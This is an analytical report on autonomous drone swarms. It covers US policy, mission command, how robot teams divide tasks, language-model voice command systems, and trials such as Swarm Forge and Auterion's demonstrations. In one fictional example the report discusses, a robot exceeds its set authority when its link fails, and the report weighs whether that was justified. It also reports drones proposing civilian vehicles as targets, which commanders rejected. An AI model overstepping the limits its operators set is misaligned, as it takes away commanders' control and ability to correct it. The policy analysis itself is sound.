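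If a weapon cannot stay within its limits, the directive requires it to stop the engagement or get further input from its operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get input, so in that case it has to stop. But a machine that stops attacking isn't necessarily safe, as the drifting Ukrainian naval drone that exploded in Constanța showed. A weapon that loses its link but remains within its limits doesn't have to stop. A swarm that keeps attacking out of contact still counts as operator-supervised, because the definition depends on the weapon's design, not on whether anyone can reach it at that moment.

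The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status" and controls that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can intervene. Feedback on status may not be enough for this. Hepworth and colleagues describe an imaginary supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant because its software gives too much weight to familiar data when choosing which beacon to follow. The soldiers mistake this for affection. A display could report the robot's position, battery and route correctly without revealing the fault. The supervisor of a swarm has to notice such faults across many machines at once, and only experiments can establish how many machines one person can supervise. The Swarm Forge solicitation adds to the difficulty, because an operator who seldom has to intervene gets little practice at it.

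By excluding unarmed platforms, the directive implies that support is separate from force. A supply robot would come under the rules if it were armed, but an unarmed machine stays outside them even when its findings lead to a strike. In "Find, Fix, Finish", the swarm carries out both reconnaissance (finding the target) and attack (finishing it) in one autonomous mission. The US Army's guidance of 1 October 2026 orders faster fielding of autonomous fires, breaching systems, resupply craft and reconnaissance systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Armies have always run supply and artillery within one organisation, so the list alone doesn't show that support and attack will merge. They would merge if software passed targets from the reconnaissance machines to the armed ones.

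The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. It should therefore be possible to name somebody responsible for every mission. With a swarm, however, all of these people might take appropriate care and the drones might still select an unlawful target. The person named may then not have made the decision that went wrong. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility for an unlawful attack.

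Under the heading "Accountability", NSPM-11 makes commanders answerable "at every level of command" for certain obligations. In context, those obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and other civil liberties, not unlawful attacks.

### When the software counts as the weapon

CSIS proposes counting target-selecting software as an autonomous weapon, which would close the gap between finding a target and striking it. The directive's definition would then cover qualifying agents whether they sit inside a munition or run as software that commands munitions. CSIS reasons that the existing definition already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, but officials still apply it to the drone or missile. If a program on a server assigns two hundred targets to two hundred drones, the program makes the lethal choices.

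Each drone in a swarm might do nothing more than fly to the coordinates it receives and explode. On its own, each would be an ordinary guided weapon. But the planning software would choose the targets, so under the CSIS definition that software would need the senior review. Updating it could require a new review even if the drones stayed the same, because the directive already requires one when a change to the algorithms takes a weapon outside its earlier approval.

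CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than its own definition. Route-planning software that sends ammunition to a battery would qualify, and three senior officials could not give serious attention to every such program. CSIS's narrower definition avoids this problem, but it leaves out software that recommends targets to a person who approves them almost automatically. Adopting it would still be worthwhile, because the review would then cover the point where a swarm's targets are chosen.

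CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomous systems now and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It argues that a military expanding autonomy needs to know which part of the system makes the lethal decision.

### Is delegating to a machine mission command?

Supporters of supervised swarms often present them as an extension of mission command, which many armies already follow. Mission command grew out of Prussian practice about 150 years ago, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. Under Australian doctrine, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, "it is not possible to exercise mission command" without a clear statement of the commander's intent. The same doctrine treats initiative as a duty, so a subordinate who lets an opportunity pass while waiting for instructions has failed.

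Hepworth and colleagues argue that armies should give machines orders in the same way. They propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". S. K. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a different idea, in which people set out in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions about their medical care. The Swarm Forge solicitation also uses the term, which could refer to either idea there.

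They object to control for three reasons: it needs a steady radio link, which an enemy can jam; it slows down machines that armies bought for their speed; and armies already assign responsibility through command, by holding officers accountable for the orders they give. But control and command have much in common. As they describe it, meaningful control doesn't require a person to steer the machine. They find four common elements in existing definitions: trained operators, a means and enough time to intervene, a well-tested design, and a system of accountability. Meaningful human command keeps the training, testing and accountability, so the main disagreement is over whether a person must be able to stop the machine while it is acting.

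A fictional story about a ground robot illustrates how command would work. A soldier is badly wounded, and anti-aircraft fire makes a helicopter rescue too dangerous. The commander gives the robot a spoken order to carry the soldier to a field hospital. The robot offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one and tells it to prioritize concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

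On a dusty stretch the robot slows down, which adds 2% to 3%, and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The robot sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the robot takes the detour at once. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

The order can be read in two ways, even though the story was written to illustrate clear intent. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the robot must wait for an answer, or only that it must send a report. The paper treats 5% as the limit of the robot's authority, so by its own account the robot exceeded that limit. Most people would still want the robot to act rather than wait beside the tree while a man bled to death.

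Suppose an armed swarm loses contact in a similar way, just as the tanks it is pursuing leave the approved area. The commander clearly wanted the tanks destroyed, so a swarm that followed the robot's reasoning would cross the boundary to serve that larger purpose. The directive instead requires a weapon that can't finish within its limits to stop or ask. American policy thus forbids in a weapon the initiative that Hepworth and colleagues praise in the robot. They nevertheless recommend meaningful human command for every military use of AI, including autonomous weapons. The story supports that recommendation much better for evacuation, where stopping can be the most dangerous choice, than for attack.

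Hepworth and colleagues also rely too heavily on the story as evidence. Robert Bunker, in a 2020 study for the Association of the United States Army, judged that machines could accept risk but could not share mutual trust. He gave mixed verdicts on understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four mixed verdicts to "yes", some with qualifications, drawing on the story. But they invented the robot and gave it those abilities. Elsewhere they describe shared understanding between people and machines as an open research problem and concede that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

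### The subordinate who can refuse

The main objection to the comparison is that mission command was designed for people. It assumes that a subordinate understands the purpose of an order as the commander does and can refuse the order.

Of the six mission-command doctrines that Hepworth and colleagues compare, five include mutual trust and five include shared understanding. The British Army's has both, along with commander's intent, unity of command and freedom of action. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines cannot return trust, but suggest that a commander's confidence in a tested machine can replace mutual trust. That is probably good enough, because a machine has no career to protect. A lieutenant who doesn't trust the commander will take no risks, since an honest mistake could end the lieutenant's career.

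The lack of shared understanding is more serious. A lieutenant sent to destroy a column of tanks knows, without being told, that the order lapses if the crews climb out with their hands up. The lieutenant also knows why the commander wanted the column destroyed, and can tell when that reason no longer applies. Engineers can program a swarm to recognise surrender, but somebody has to anticipate it, along with every other circumstance that would change a sensible officer's mind.

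Soldiers must also refuse plainly criminal orders. Designers can similarly make a machine reject a target inside a protected area, and Hepworth and colleagues want robots to be able to answer a commander with "counterplans". But such refusals cover only the cases that somebody foresaw, and whoever set the limits can remove them. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American troops depend, so a manufacturer could not insist on a refusal that the military didn't want. A soldier's refusal protects civilians from a criminal commander because the commander can't switch it off. A criminal order to two hundred drones needs many people's cooperation if each drone has its own operator, but may need only one person's if a single supervisor controls them all.

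Defenders can answer that soldiers often obey criminal orders, and that some commit crimes nobody ordered, out of rage or fear. A machine feels neither and can record every instruction it receives. This is a good argument for machines as well-behaved weapons, but it doesn't make them subordinates. A lieutenant who goes beyond the commander's intent and kills civilians can stand trial for it, which is partly why it is reasonable to give lieutenants so much freedom. Hepworth and colleagues expect robots to hold "the equivalent of a rank", as a symbol of what they are fit to do. In NSPM-11, by contrast, the chain of command is a succession of "individuals", and one of them would still have to take responsibility for the choices of a robot with a rank.

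## How does a task pass from a commander to a group of machines?

An order to a group of machines goes through seven stages. A commander states an aim and its limits. A person or a program translates these into parameters, such as an area, a deadline and a list of permitted actions. The system then divides the task into subtasks, allocates them among the machines, carries them out, reallocates them if a machine drops out, and reports back. Each stage involves decisions, and the commander makes only some of them.

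The process is easier to follow with an unarmed example. Suppose a fire has damaged a chemical depot, and a commander has three ground robots, A, B and C, with gas sensors. The commander's order is: "Find out by noon where the depot is contaminated. Stay out of the fuel store, and don't disturb anything." A real survey would be more complicated.

### Turning an aim into parameters

The robots can't use the order as it stands. The area and the deadline are easy to enter in the software, and the fuel store can become a zone that no route may enter. But the software also needs numbers the commander never mentioned, such as the number of readings to take in each room and the concentration that counts as contaminated. If the operator doesn't supply them, the software uses default values that an engineer chose, perhaps years earlier and for a different chemical.

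"Don't disturb anything" is harder to translate. To a soldier it means leaving doors shut, not knocking over drums and not driving through puddles, which could spread the chemical. The software may have a setting for doors but none for puddles. Whoever designed the settings therefore decided how much of the commander's limit would reach the robots.

Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, give the example of a soldier who tells a squad of robots to "watch a shed in the back". The soldier can see which building is the shed, but if the robots haven't mapped the yard yet, their map has nothing that matches the word "shed".

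Young and Kott, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two ways to give such a squad orders. In "sequencing", the controller gives each robot its own task and adjusts the timing as they go. In a "playbook", the controller picks a prepared plan of coordinated actions, changes a few parameters and tells the whole squad to run it. The controller can also start with a play and then take over one robot. Sequencing leaves more decisions with the controller but takes more attention than a soldier in combat can spare. A playbook saves attention because its author has already decided how the robots will work together, so a commander who selects "survey building" accepts choices made by someone who hadn't seen this depot.

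### Spoken orders and the Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon wants software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a whole fleet. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which adopts commercial technology, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group co-sponsors the challenge, wants commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Companies compete in rounds of increasing difficulty and drop out if they fail one. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* notes that the fleet will mix drones from different makers, whereas earlier Navy trials used very simple or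 choreographed manoeuvres.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes one of the sample orders in the guidance to companies. The vehicles are to hold position, save their batteries and wait for more orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't specify what counts as a threat or what the vehicles may do when one crosses the line. Soldiers would know both from their briefing and their rules of engagement. If nobody has given the orchestrator that information, it will have to come from the system's designers or its language model.

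At least two of the successful entries included a language model from OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). People familiar with the plans said that the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have any authority over targets. Some defence officials also want to restrict generative AI to translation. That boundary is sensible, but translation can include the most important decision. The model could translate "Clear the yard" into an instruction to search the area or to attack it. This distinction will matter more in the later stages of the challenge, which cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually "launch to termination".

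*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such translation can work. The system converts speech to text, and a small language model then fills in a form with four entries: an action from a list of 13, the drone or team that should perform it, any details, and a confidence score. The model runs on a local computer, so it does not need a link to a data centre, which an enemy may cut. The test used synthetic voices in 11 regional accents, with and without background noise.

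The system identified both the action and the addressee correctly in 70.5% of commands with clean audio and 62.9% with noise. Without a step that corrects words that sound alike, the figures were 50.6% and 42.5%. The system identified actions more accurately than addressees, partly because the speech recogniser wrote "too" for "two" or "read" for "red". To make the test hard, the researchers also left the addressee out of about 15% of commands, as an overloaded operator might.

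The system acts on a command only if its confidence score is high enough, and otherwise prompts the operator to confirm or repeat it, so these figures do not mean that the drones would do the wrong thing 30% of the time. The safeguard works if the score is low when the interpretation is wrong, and if the operator isn't so tired of prompts that they confirm everything.

Ameri and colleagues require confirmation of certain critical commands, such as aborting the mission, even when the score is high. This is reasonable for a survey, where an accidental abort wastes a flight, but an armed swarm should obey an order to stop immediately and require confirmation of an order to attack. Ameri and colleagues did not have to deal with this problem because their list of actions contains no attack command.

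Other systems put more checks between the language model and the machines. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a system that screens each order with a safety classifier and gives the language model a list of permitted actions. Conventional software then checks the resulting plan before a simulated swarm carries it out. In *SkySim* (2026), the instructions to the language model include a minimum height of half a metre for every drone, and software parses the model's answer before using it. A numeric limit is a good start, but the model may still fail to follow it. Checking that the answer is a well-formed list of coordinates doesn't show that every height meets the minimum, so conventional code has to test each height separately.

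*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, 2026) tested six language models on four simulated missions and reported limitations as well as potential. How the Orchestrator entries compare is still unknown. The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced, but it will publish results only when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators are testing the entries live and checking whether they reduce the operator's workload. Entries from companies competing for $100 million should do better than a small model in a university experiment, but they will also have to handle real voices under stress, which are harder to understand than synthetic ones.

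### Dividing the task and bidding for the parts

Once the depot survey is in a form that software can use, the system divides it into three places to visit: the gate, the hall and the bay. In one arrangement that Young and Kott describe, a "chief robot" receives the mission from a person, divides it into tasks, assigns them to the other robots, collects their reports and revises the plan. The division limits how the robots can share the work. If the software treats the hall and the bay as one task, the same robot has to survey both, even if another is idle beside the bay.

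The robots can then allocate the places by bidding. Each robot calculates a bid for each place and sends it to the others. Here the bid is the robot's travel time in minutes, so lower is better.

| Robot | Gate | Hall | Bay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The simplest rule is to accept the lowest bid first. A gets the gate with a bid of 2 minutes. Of the remaining bids, C's bid of 4 minutes for the bay is the lowest, so C gets it. B is left with the hall, which takes 8 minutes, and the total is 14 minutes.

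A better plan sends A to the hall (3), B to the gate (3) and C to the bay (4), for a total of 10 minutes. A's journey is one minute longer, but B's is five minutes shorter, and the last robot arrives after 4 minutes instead of 8. There are only six ways to match three robots with three places, so it is easy to check that none does better. With ten robots and ten places there are more than 3.6 million, so the software needs a faster method than trying them all.

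Taking the lowest bid first can produce much worse results. If an obstacle raised B's travel time to the hall from 8 minutes to 80, the rule would still send B there, and the total would be 86 minutes, while the best plan would still take 10.

A central planner that has all the bids can find the best plan, but the team then depends on that planner. *The American Way of Swarm* (Schuety and Will, 2018), a thesis by two US Air Force officers, criticised central control for relying on perfect communication and overloading the human controller. Robots can instead plan among themselves. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA) describes a method in which the first robot makes a plan and passes it to the second, which plans around it, and so on. The method's developers proved that it always performs at least 50% as well as the best central plan. But their proof is for robots gathering information,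 so the guarantee doesn't apply to travel times like those at the depot.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) is a widely used bidding method. Each robot first builds a list, or bundle, of the tasks it can do best. The robots then compare bids, and if two have claimed the same task, the one with the worse bid gives it up. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that CBBA guarantees an allocation without conflicts, though such an allocation can still be a poor one. CBBA treats each task separately, so the paper proposes letting robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks.

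No person decided that A should go to the hall. Engineers decided that the bids would be travel times, which don't reflect sensor quality, so the fastest robot could win a task even if it has the worst sensor. They also decided that the software would minimise the total travel time rather than the longest single journey. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) explains that these two aims can produce different plans. Minimising the longest journey spreads the work across the team, while minimising the total can give several neighbouring places to one robot. At the depot, the same plan is best on both measures. When the measures favour different plans, a commander with a noon deadline needs the plan that keeps the longest journey as short as possible, while a commander whose robots are low on battery needs the one with the lowest total.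 The commander ought to make that choice but may not know that it exists.

### Carrying out the task and losing a robot

During the survey, each robot chooses its own path and avoids obstacles, but its assignment can still change. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes a design in which a robot continually checks the latest messages to confirm that it is still the winner of its task. In CBBA, a robot that loses a task moves on to the next one on its list.

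Suppose A then stops transmitting on its way to the hall. If the bids haven't changed, B takes the hall as well as the gate, because its bid of 8 is lower than C's 9. In practice the software would calculate new bids from B's and C's current positions, which might change the result. Either way, the team can reassign the hall without waiting for a person.

However, an engineer, or perhaps the operator, had to decide how long a robot can be silent before the team treats it as lost. If the limit is ten seconds, the team may treat A as lost when it has only passed behind a steel door, and both A and B will survey the hall. If it is ten minutes, the survey may be delayed by that long. Surveying the hall twice does little harm, and a second set of readings may even be useful. But if the task were a strike, the second machine might hit people who had come to help the wounded. A time limit that suits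 surveys may therefore be dangerous on an armed machine.

Lott and Honary tested how unreliable links affect six allocation methods. In their main experiment, four simulated robots visited ten targets under 25 different communication conditions. If the message that a target is complete is lost, another robot may visit that target again. They also report that, in earlier tests, a CBBA variant left some tasks unassigned.

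Two of the six methods allocated ten targets stably in every condition tested, but three others, including the CBBA variant, became unstable or failed as communication got worse. One of those three, which repeatedly improves complete plans for the team, had the shortest longest journey on average, at 24.49 steps. DMCHBA, which solves a matching problem instead of holding an auction, was stable and almost as fast, at 24.78 steps. It also sent the fewest messages and, with perfect communication, needed about 5 milliseconds of computation, while the other method needed more than a second. Bidding is therefore not obviously the best choice for a battlefield with jamming. Even these results are probably optimistic, because the messages that robots used to avoid colliding always arrived in the simulation.

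It can be hard to tell who made the decisions in an armed team, even when everything works. Breaking Defense describes a Swarm Forge experiment on 8 January 2026 in which one drone led three others that struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, said a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be true if the operator chose the tanks and the leader drone found them again. But American policy classifies weapons mainly by who selects the targets, and the two accounts suggest different answers to that question.

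### Reporting back and keeping a log

When the robots send their readings, software combines them into a map for the commander. The map has to distinguish clean rooms from rooms that nobody has measured. If robot A stopped halfway through the hall and robot B didn't arrive before noon, the other half of the hall has no readings. If the map colours every area green unless a sensor has found contamination, soldiers would enter that half without protection.

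*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* adds that people need to be sure that safety-critical information is accurate, but that checking it takes time. Even a delay of seconds or minutes may be a problem in a fast-moving operation. The commander decides whether the soldiers go in, but relies on other people's decisions about what the map shows and how much checking is enough.

Investigators need a detailed log to establish afterwards who decided what. It should contain the order in the commander's own words, the parameters the software derived from it, and the version of the software on each robot. It should also record every bid and assignment, and when each robot received each message, because a robot can act only on messages that have arrived. If the log begins with the parameters, nobody can tell whether the commander forgot to say "don't disturb anything" or the software dropped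 it. Some of the records may exist only on A, inside a hall that nobody can enter safely. Legal responsibility for a failure is a separate question, but it will be hard to settle without these records.

### Where the chain breaks

A communications failure is more confusing than the loss of a robot. If a steel roof collapses and cuts A off from B and C while all three are still working, each side treats the other as lost. B and C take over the hall, while A finishes the hall and then sets off for the gate and the bay. The robots do the whole survey twice.

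Designers can prevent this by allowing only a majority of the team to change the plan. B and C are two out of three, so they can reallocate the hall, while A finishes its own task and stops. But if jamming breaks a large swarm into several small groups, there may be no group with a majority, so no machine takes over the tasks of those that are really lost. Whether to require a majority depends on whether doing a task twice is worse than leaving it undone.

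The operator may also be cut off without realising it. If the screen still shows A at its last known position, the operator may assume the abort button still works on it. The Orchestrator guidance, as quoted by Breaking Defense, requires displays that give a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control".

Limits can also be lost after the translation stage. Suppose the commander didn't want B in the hall because its motor might ignite vapour there. The original plan avoided this problem by giving the hall to A. When A stops responding, B wins the hall with a bid of 8 against C's 9. If the software treated the ban as part of the first plan only, it will send B into the hall to save a minute. If it attached the ban to the hall, it will send C instead. Some voice systems reject commands they don't recognise, but that wouldn't help here because "survey the hall"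 is a valid command. Testers would find the fault only if they removed a robot partway through the task and checked every limit again.

Software updates can cause similar trouble. Suppose an update to B makes it estimate travel time in a straight line, ignoring walls, and its bid for the hall falls from 8 minutes to 2. The team now sends A to the gate, B to the hall and C to the bay, for an estimated total of 8 minutes, but the journeys really take 14. An error in one robot has changed the task of another whose software has not changed, so testing B alone might not reveal the problem. The whole team would need testing after an update to any member.

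Machines that learn can change their behavior without a software update. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, expect military machines to keep learning during an operation how the people and machines around them behave. Learning before an operation is easier to test, but it also makes it harder to say who decided. Schuety and Will had a program play hundreds of thousands of simulated games to find good rules for drones defending a base. In the game, average damage to the base fell by 78–82%. No officer wrote the resulting rules, though officers could still choose the game, define success and approve the rules.

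An enemy can also exploit the chain. Kott and Stump warn that adversaries will jam links, give machines misleading information and plant malicious software on them. In a team, one machine's false report becomes the basis for another's plan. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* describes errors and malfunctions as having a snowball effect on the other members. If a deceived sensor reports that the hall is clean, C may take a short cut through it and carry the chemical into the bay. Secure messages help against forgery, but they prove only that the report came from the right robot, not that its sensor was right.

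Two groups of machines can cause trouble together even when neither malfunctions. Kott and Stump expect machines to interact, willingly or not, with those of enemies and civilians. Suppose two countries each have 200 drones, programmed to keep one more drone at the border than the other side has. One sends a drone, the other responds with two, the first raises its number to three, and so on. If each response takes a second, one side will have committed all its drones in a little over three minutes. Each commander may have approved a modest defensive rule, and neither decided to mass 200 drones. A fixed maximum would stop the escalation, but only if someone had foreseen the problem and set a limit in advance. Neither country can test how the two systems interact, because neither has the other's software.

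### When all the machines make the same mistake

Using several machines is often a good way to catch errors, since the others can outvote one that is wrong. Suppose five robots each report whether a room is contaminated, and each is wrong with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or all five err:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

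The team is therefore wrong about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single robot. But if all five robots always make the same error at the same time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, so the four extra robots don't improve accuracy.

Real teams will usually fall in between, and even a small shared error can make the majority wrong much more often. Suppose each robot is still wrong 10% of the time, but one percentage point of that comes from a fault that affects all five at once. The majority is then wrong about 1.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as with independent errors.

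Machines of the same type are likely to share errors because they have the same sensors and software, and a faulty update can reach all of them on the same day. If five identical sensors can't detect a particular chemical, they will all give a clean reading in a room contaminated with it, and a commander may mistake the matching readings for strong evidence. A sixth sensor could help only if it were of a different kind, though it would not have to be more accurate. If each kind were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong together only 1% of the time. They would disagree 18% of the time, and someone would then have to decide whether to send a robot back or treat the room as contaminated.

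## What have machine teams done in trials and in war?

Researchers have flown groups of cooperating drones for about twenty years, and a few small groups have now been used in combat. Their performance is hard to judge because most published accounts come from the companies that sell the software or the governments that pay for it. A useful account gives the number of machines and their task, and separates what the machines decided from what a person decided. Ideally, someone with no stake in the result also supports it.

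### Trials up to 2021

Early drone experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 took weeks to plan, according to RUSI. The drones could not process their own data, so they relied on a computer on the ground. By 2015, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station. In late 2016, three F/A-18 fighters launched about 100 small Perdix drones in a demonstration.

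From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme intended to let small infantry units fight in cities alongside large teams of air and ground robots. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN built the systems, and researchers wrote "swarm tactics" for them. These tactics resemble the playbooks that Young and Kott describe. A swarm commander chose a tactic, and algorithms turned it into instructions for the robots.

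The sixth and last field experiment took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. In a text carried by ASDNews (2021), DARPA says the programme's testbed had "hundreds" of robots, including backpack-sized rovers, but does not say how many were used in the final experiment. Timothy Chung, the programme's manager, said the capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". Just over four years later, the Pentagon admitted in its Swarm Forge solicitation that it lacked the inventory and doctrine for massed robots. The experiments may well have succeeded as research, but they did not produce a force that soldiers could use.

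Britain had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Janes (2021) reported that 20 drones flew more than 220 sorties beyond their operators' sight during a two-week demonstration. Three operators managed all 20 while analysing the sensor data. Blue Bear, a company, led the work under a £2.5 million contract.

### Eight drones over eight weeks

British government scientists tested two systems for the Army's latest swarm project, one from Blue Bear, now part of the Swedish firm Saab, and the other from a group of companies led by Applied Intuition. The first phase ended in April 2026, according to Forces News. Soldiers have since spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones, and the Army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027.

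Eight drones are fewer than the 20 used in 2021, but the operators in 2021 used Blue Bear's own control system, whereas soldiers now have the equipment themselves. The soldiers will probably find faults that its designers would miss, so giving them the equipment is better progress than using more drones would have been.

It is less clear what the eight drones decided. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, describes the trials as demonstrations of "collective control" and lists reconnaissance among the intended tasks. It doesn't say whether the drones divided an area among themselves, or what happened if one dropped out. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters describes true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups", which covers how the robots are commanded but not how well they coordinate. Dstl gives no figures for the drones' performance,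 and its praise is not independent because it delivered the project with the companies.

Britain, the United States and Australia also ran a joint swarm experiment in 2026. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that troops launched up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain in June. The drones scanned designated areas while software coordinated the mission and sent pictures to the user. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, says the biggest achievement was sharing data between the three countries' swarms. A British swarm sent its findings to a British server, which passed them to American and Australian servers.

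The three countries took turns flying, so their drones did not form one swarm. The data also went through servers on the ground, so if an enemy jammed a swarm's link to its server, the allies would stop receiving its data, even if its drones could still communicate with one another. The three countries had to agree beforehand on what a swarm may do, but the British Army's article doesn't list the rules they chose.

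### Who chose the targets in Florida and Maryland?

In January 2026, a leader drone guided others towards inflatable tanks in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge experiment at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida. Accounts differ on the number of drones. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes four, of which only some carried explosives. The software company Auterion (2026) counted three strike drones, each of which destroyed its own target. Both counts could be right if the leader was unarmed.

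Auterion says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach, and kept the drones out of one another's way. A defence official confirmed to DefenseScoop that one operator commanded the group but, when asked, did not specify whether or how the group used AI. Auterion also claims to have shown that swarm tactics are "operational, not theoretical". That claim is too strong because the targets were three inflatable tanks that could not return fire.

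Auterion's later demonstration, on a farm in Maryland, is better evidence because the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson was there. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) relays her account in Ukrainian. Five small quadcopters took off from a cornfield and formed a V. On a handheld screen, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's image of a working British tank from the Cold War and selected five patches of pixels, one for each drone. The operator lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives, and one caught fire.

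In this demonstration the operator decided what to attack and whether to attack, the decisions that matter most in law. The operator also assigned each drone a different part of the tank to hit, so the drones had no work to divide. On their own, the drones only kept their aim points in view and steered towards them, which a single guided missile can also do. Letting one operator launch five such weapons with one button saves labour, but it provides little evidence about how machines cooperate.

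Auterion has announced larger groups. Rozouvan, in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, reports 20 drones at an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025 and 10 in Munich that December. The Munich group combined eight attack drones with two fixed-wing scouts, from three manufacturers. Getting drones from different makers to work together is harder than adding more of one model, and more useful to an army that buys from several suppliers. InternetUA reports that the company has also run two groups of 11 at once. All these figures come from Auterion, which also claims that the software could support hundreds of drones.

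### One drone that chose for itself

The Swedish test of January 2026 was almost the reverse of the Maryland demonstration, with only one drone, which chose its own target. The drone was a cheap loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, built under a programme called ALMA, and ran software from a Swedish start-up, Scaleout Systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, it searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication with anyone.

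A person pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by to take over. People had also set the mission's limits beforehand, and Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. Those limits make a trial much safer. If the only vehicles inside the area are targets that the testers put there, the drone can rank them badly without endangering anyone. In a town, the same software would have to recognise everything it must not attack.

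The published details come from the developers' own video and posts, and NATO had placed no order when Tom's Hardware wrote about them. The software needs little computing power. In a separate test in February, Scaleout ran target recognition on a small computer that hobbyists can buy. Other armed groups could probably build something similar, and they may be less careful about the map.

The ALMA drone was not part of a team, so it can't show how a swarm would behave, but it does show that an army wouldn't need a swarm to let a machine choose its target. The Maryland group had several drones and left that choice to a person. The number of machines and their authority over targets are separate, and a headline about an "autonomous swarm" can leave unclear which has increased.

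### The white pickups

The most informative public result from Swarm Forge is a failure in a June 2026 trial, in which drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups outside the designated area of operations, but human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably reverted to earlier training, in which developers had taught them to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert.

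The official did not name the companies, but had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing result, so the admission is more credible than most claims of success. Confusing a Chevrolet with a Toyota is a recognition error that more varied training pictures might correct. Conventional software should have blocked the proposed targets outside the area before a commander saw them, because a program can compare a vehicle's position with a boundary on a map without recognising the vehicle.

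The commanders could reject the pickups only because the drones needed approval to attack. The official described people in these trials as "over" the loop, a position between in the loop and out of it, but then explained that a commander confirms the choice of target, which the usual definitions count as being in the loop. If the drones had been free to attack unless somebody stopped them, the same mistake could have destroyed the pickups while the commander was looking at another part of the screen. The June result cannot show how reliably a person catches such errors when there are many proposed targets to review.

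The official said no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon wanted, so it hopes to combine several. Another company in the competition told Bloomberg that radio links between the drones were hard to set up properly. The Pentagon had chosen 27 participants and planned a harder trial for September, in which several drones would take off from one launcher.

### Announcements and company claims

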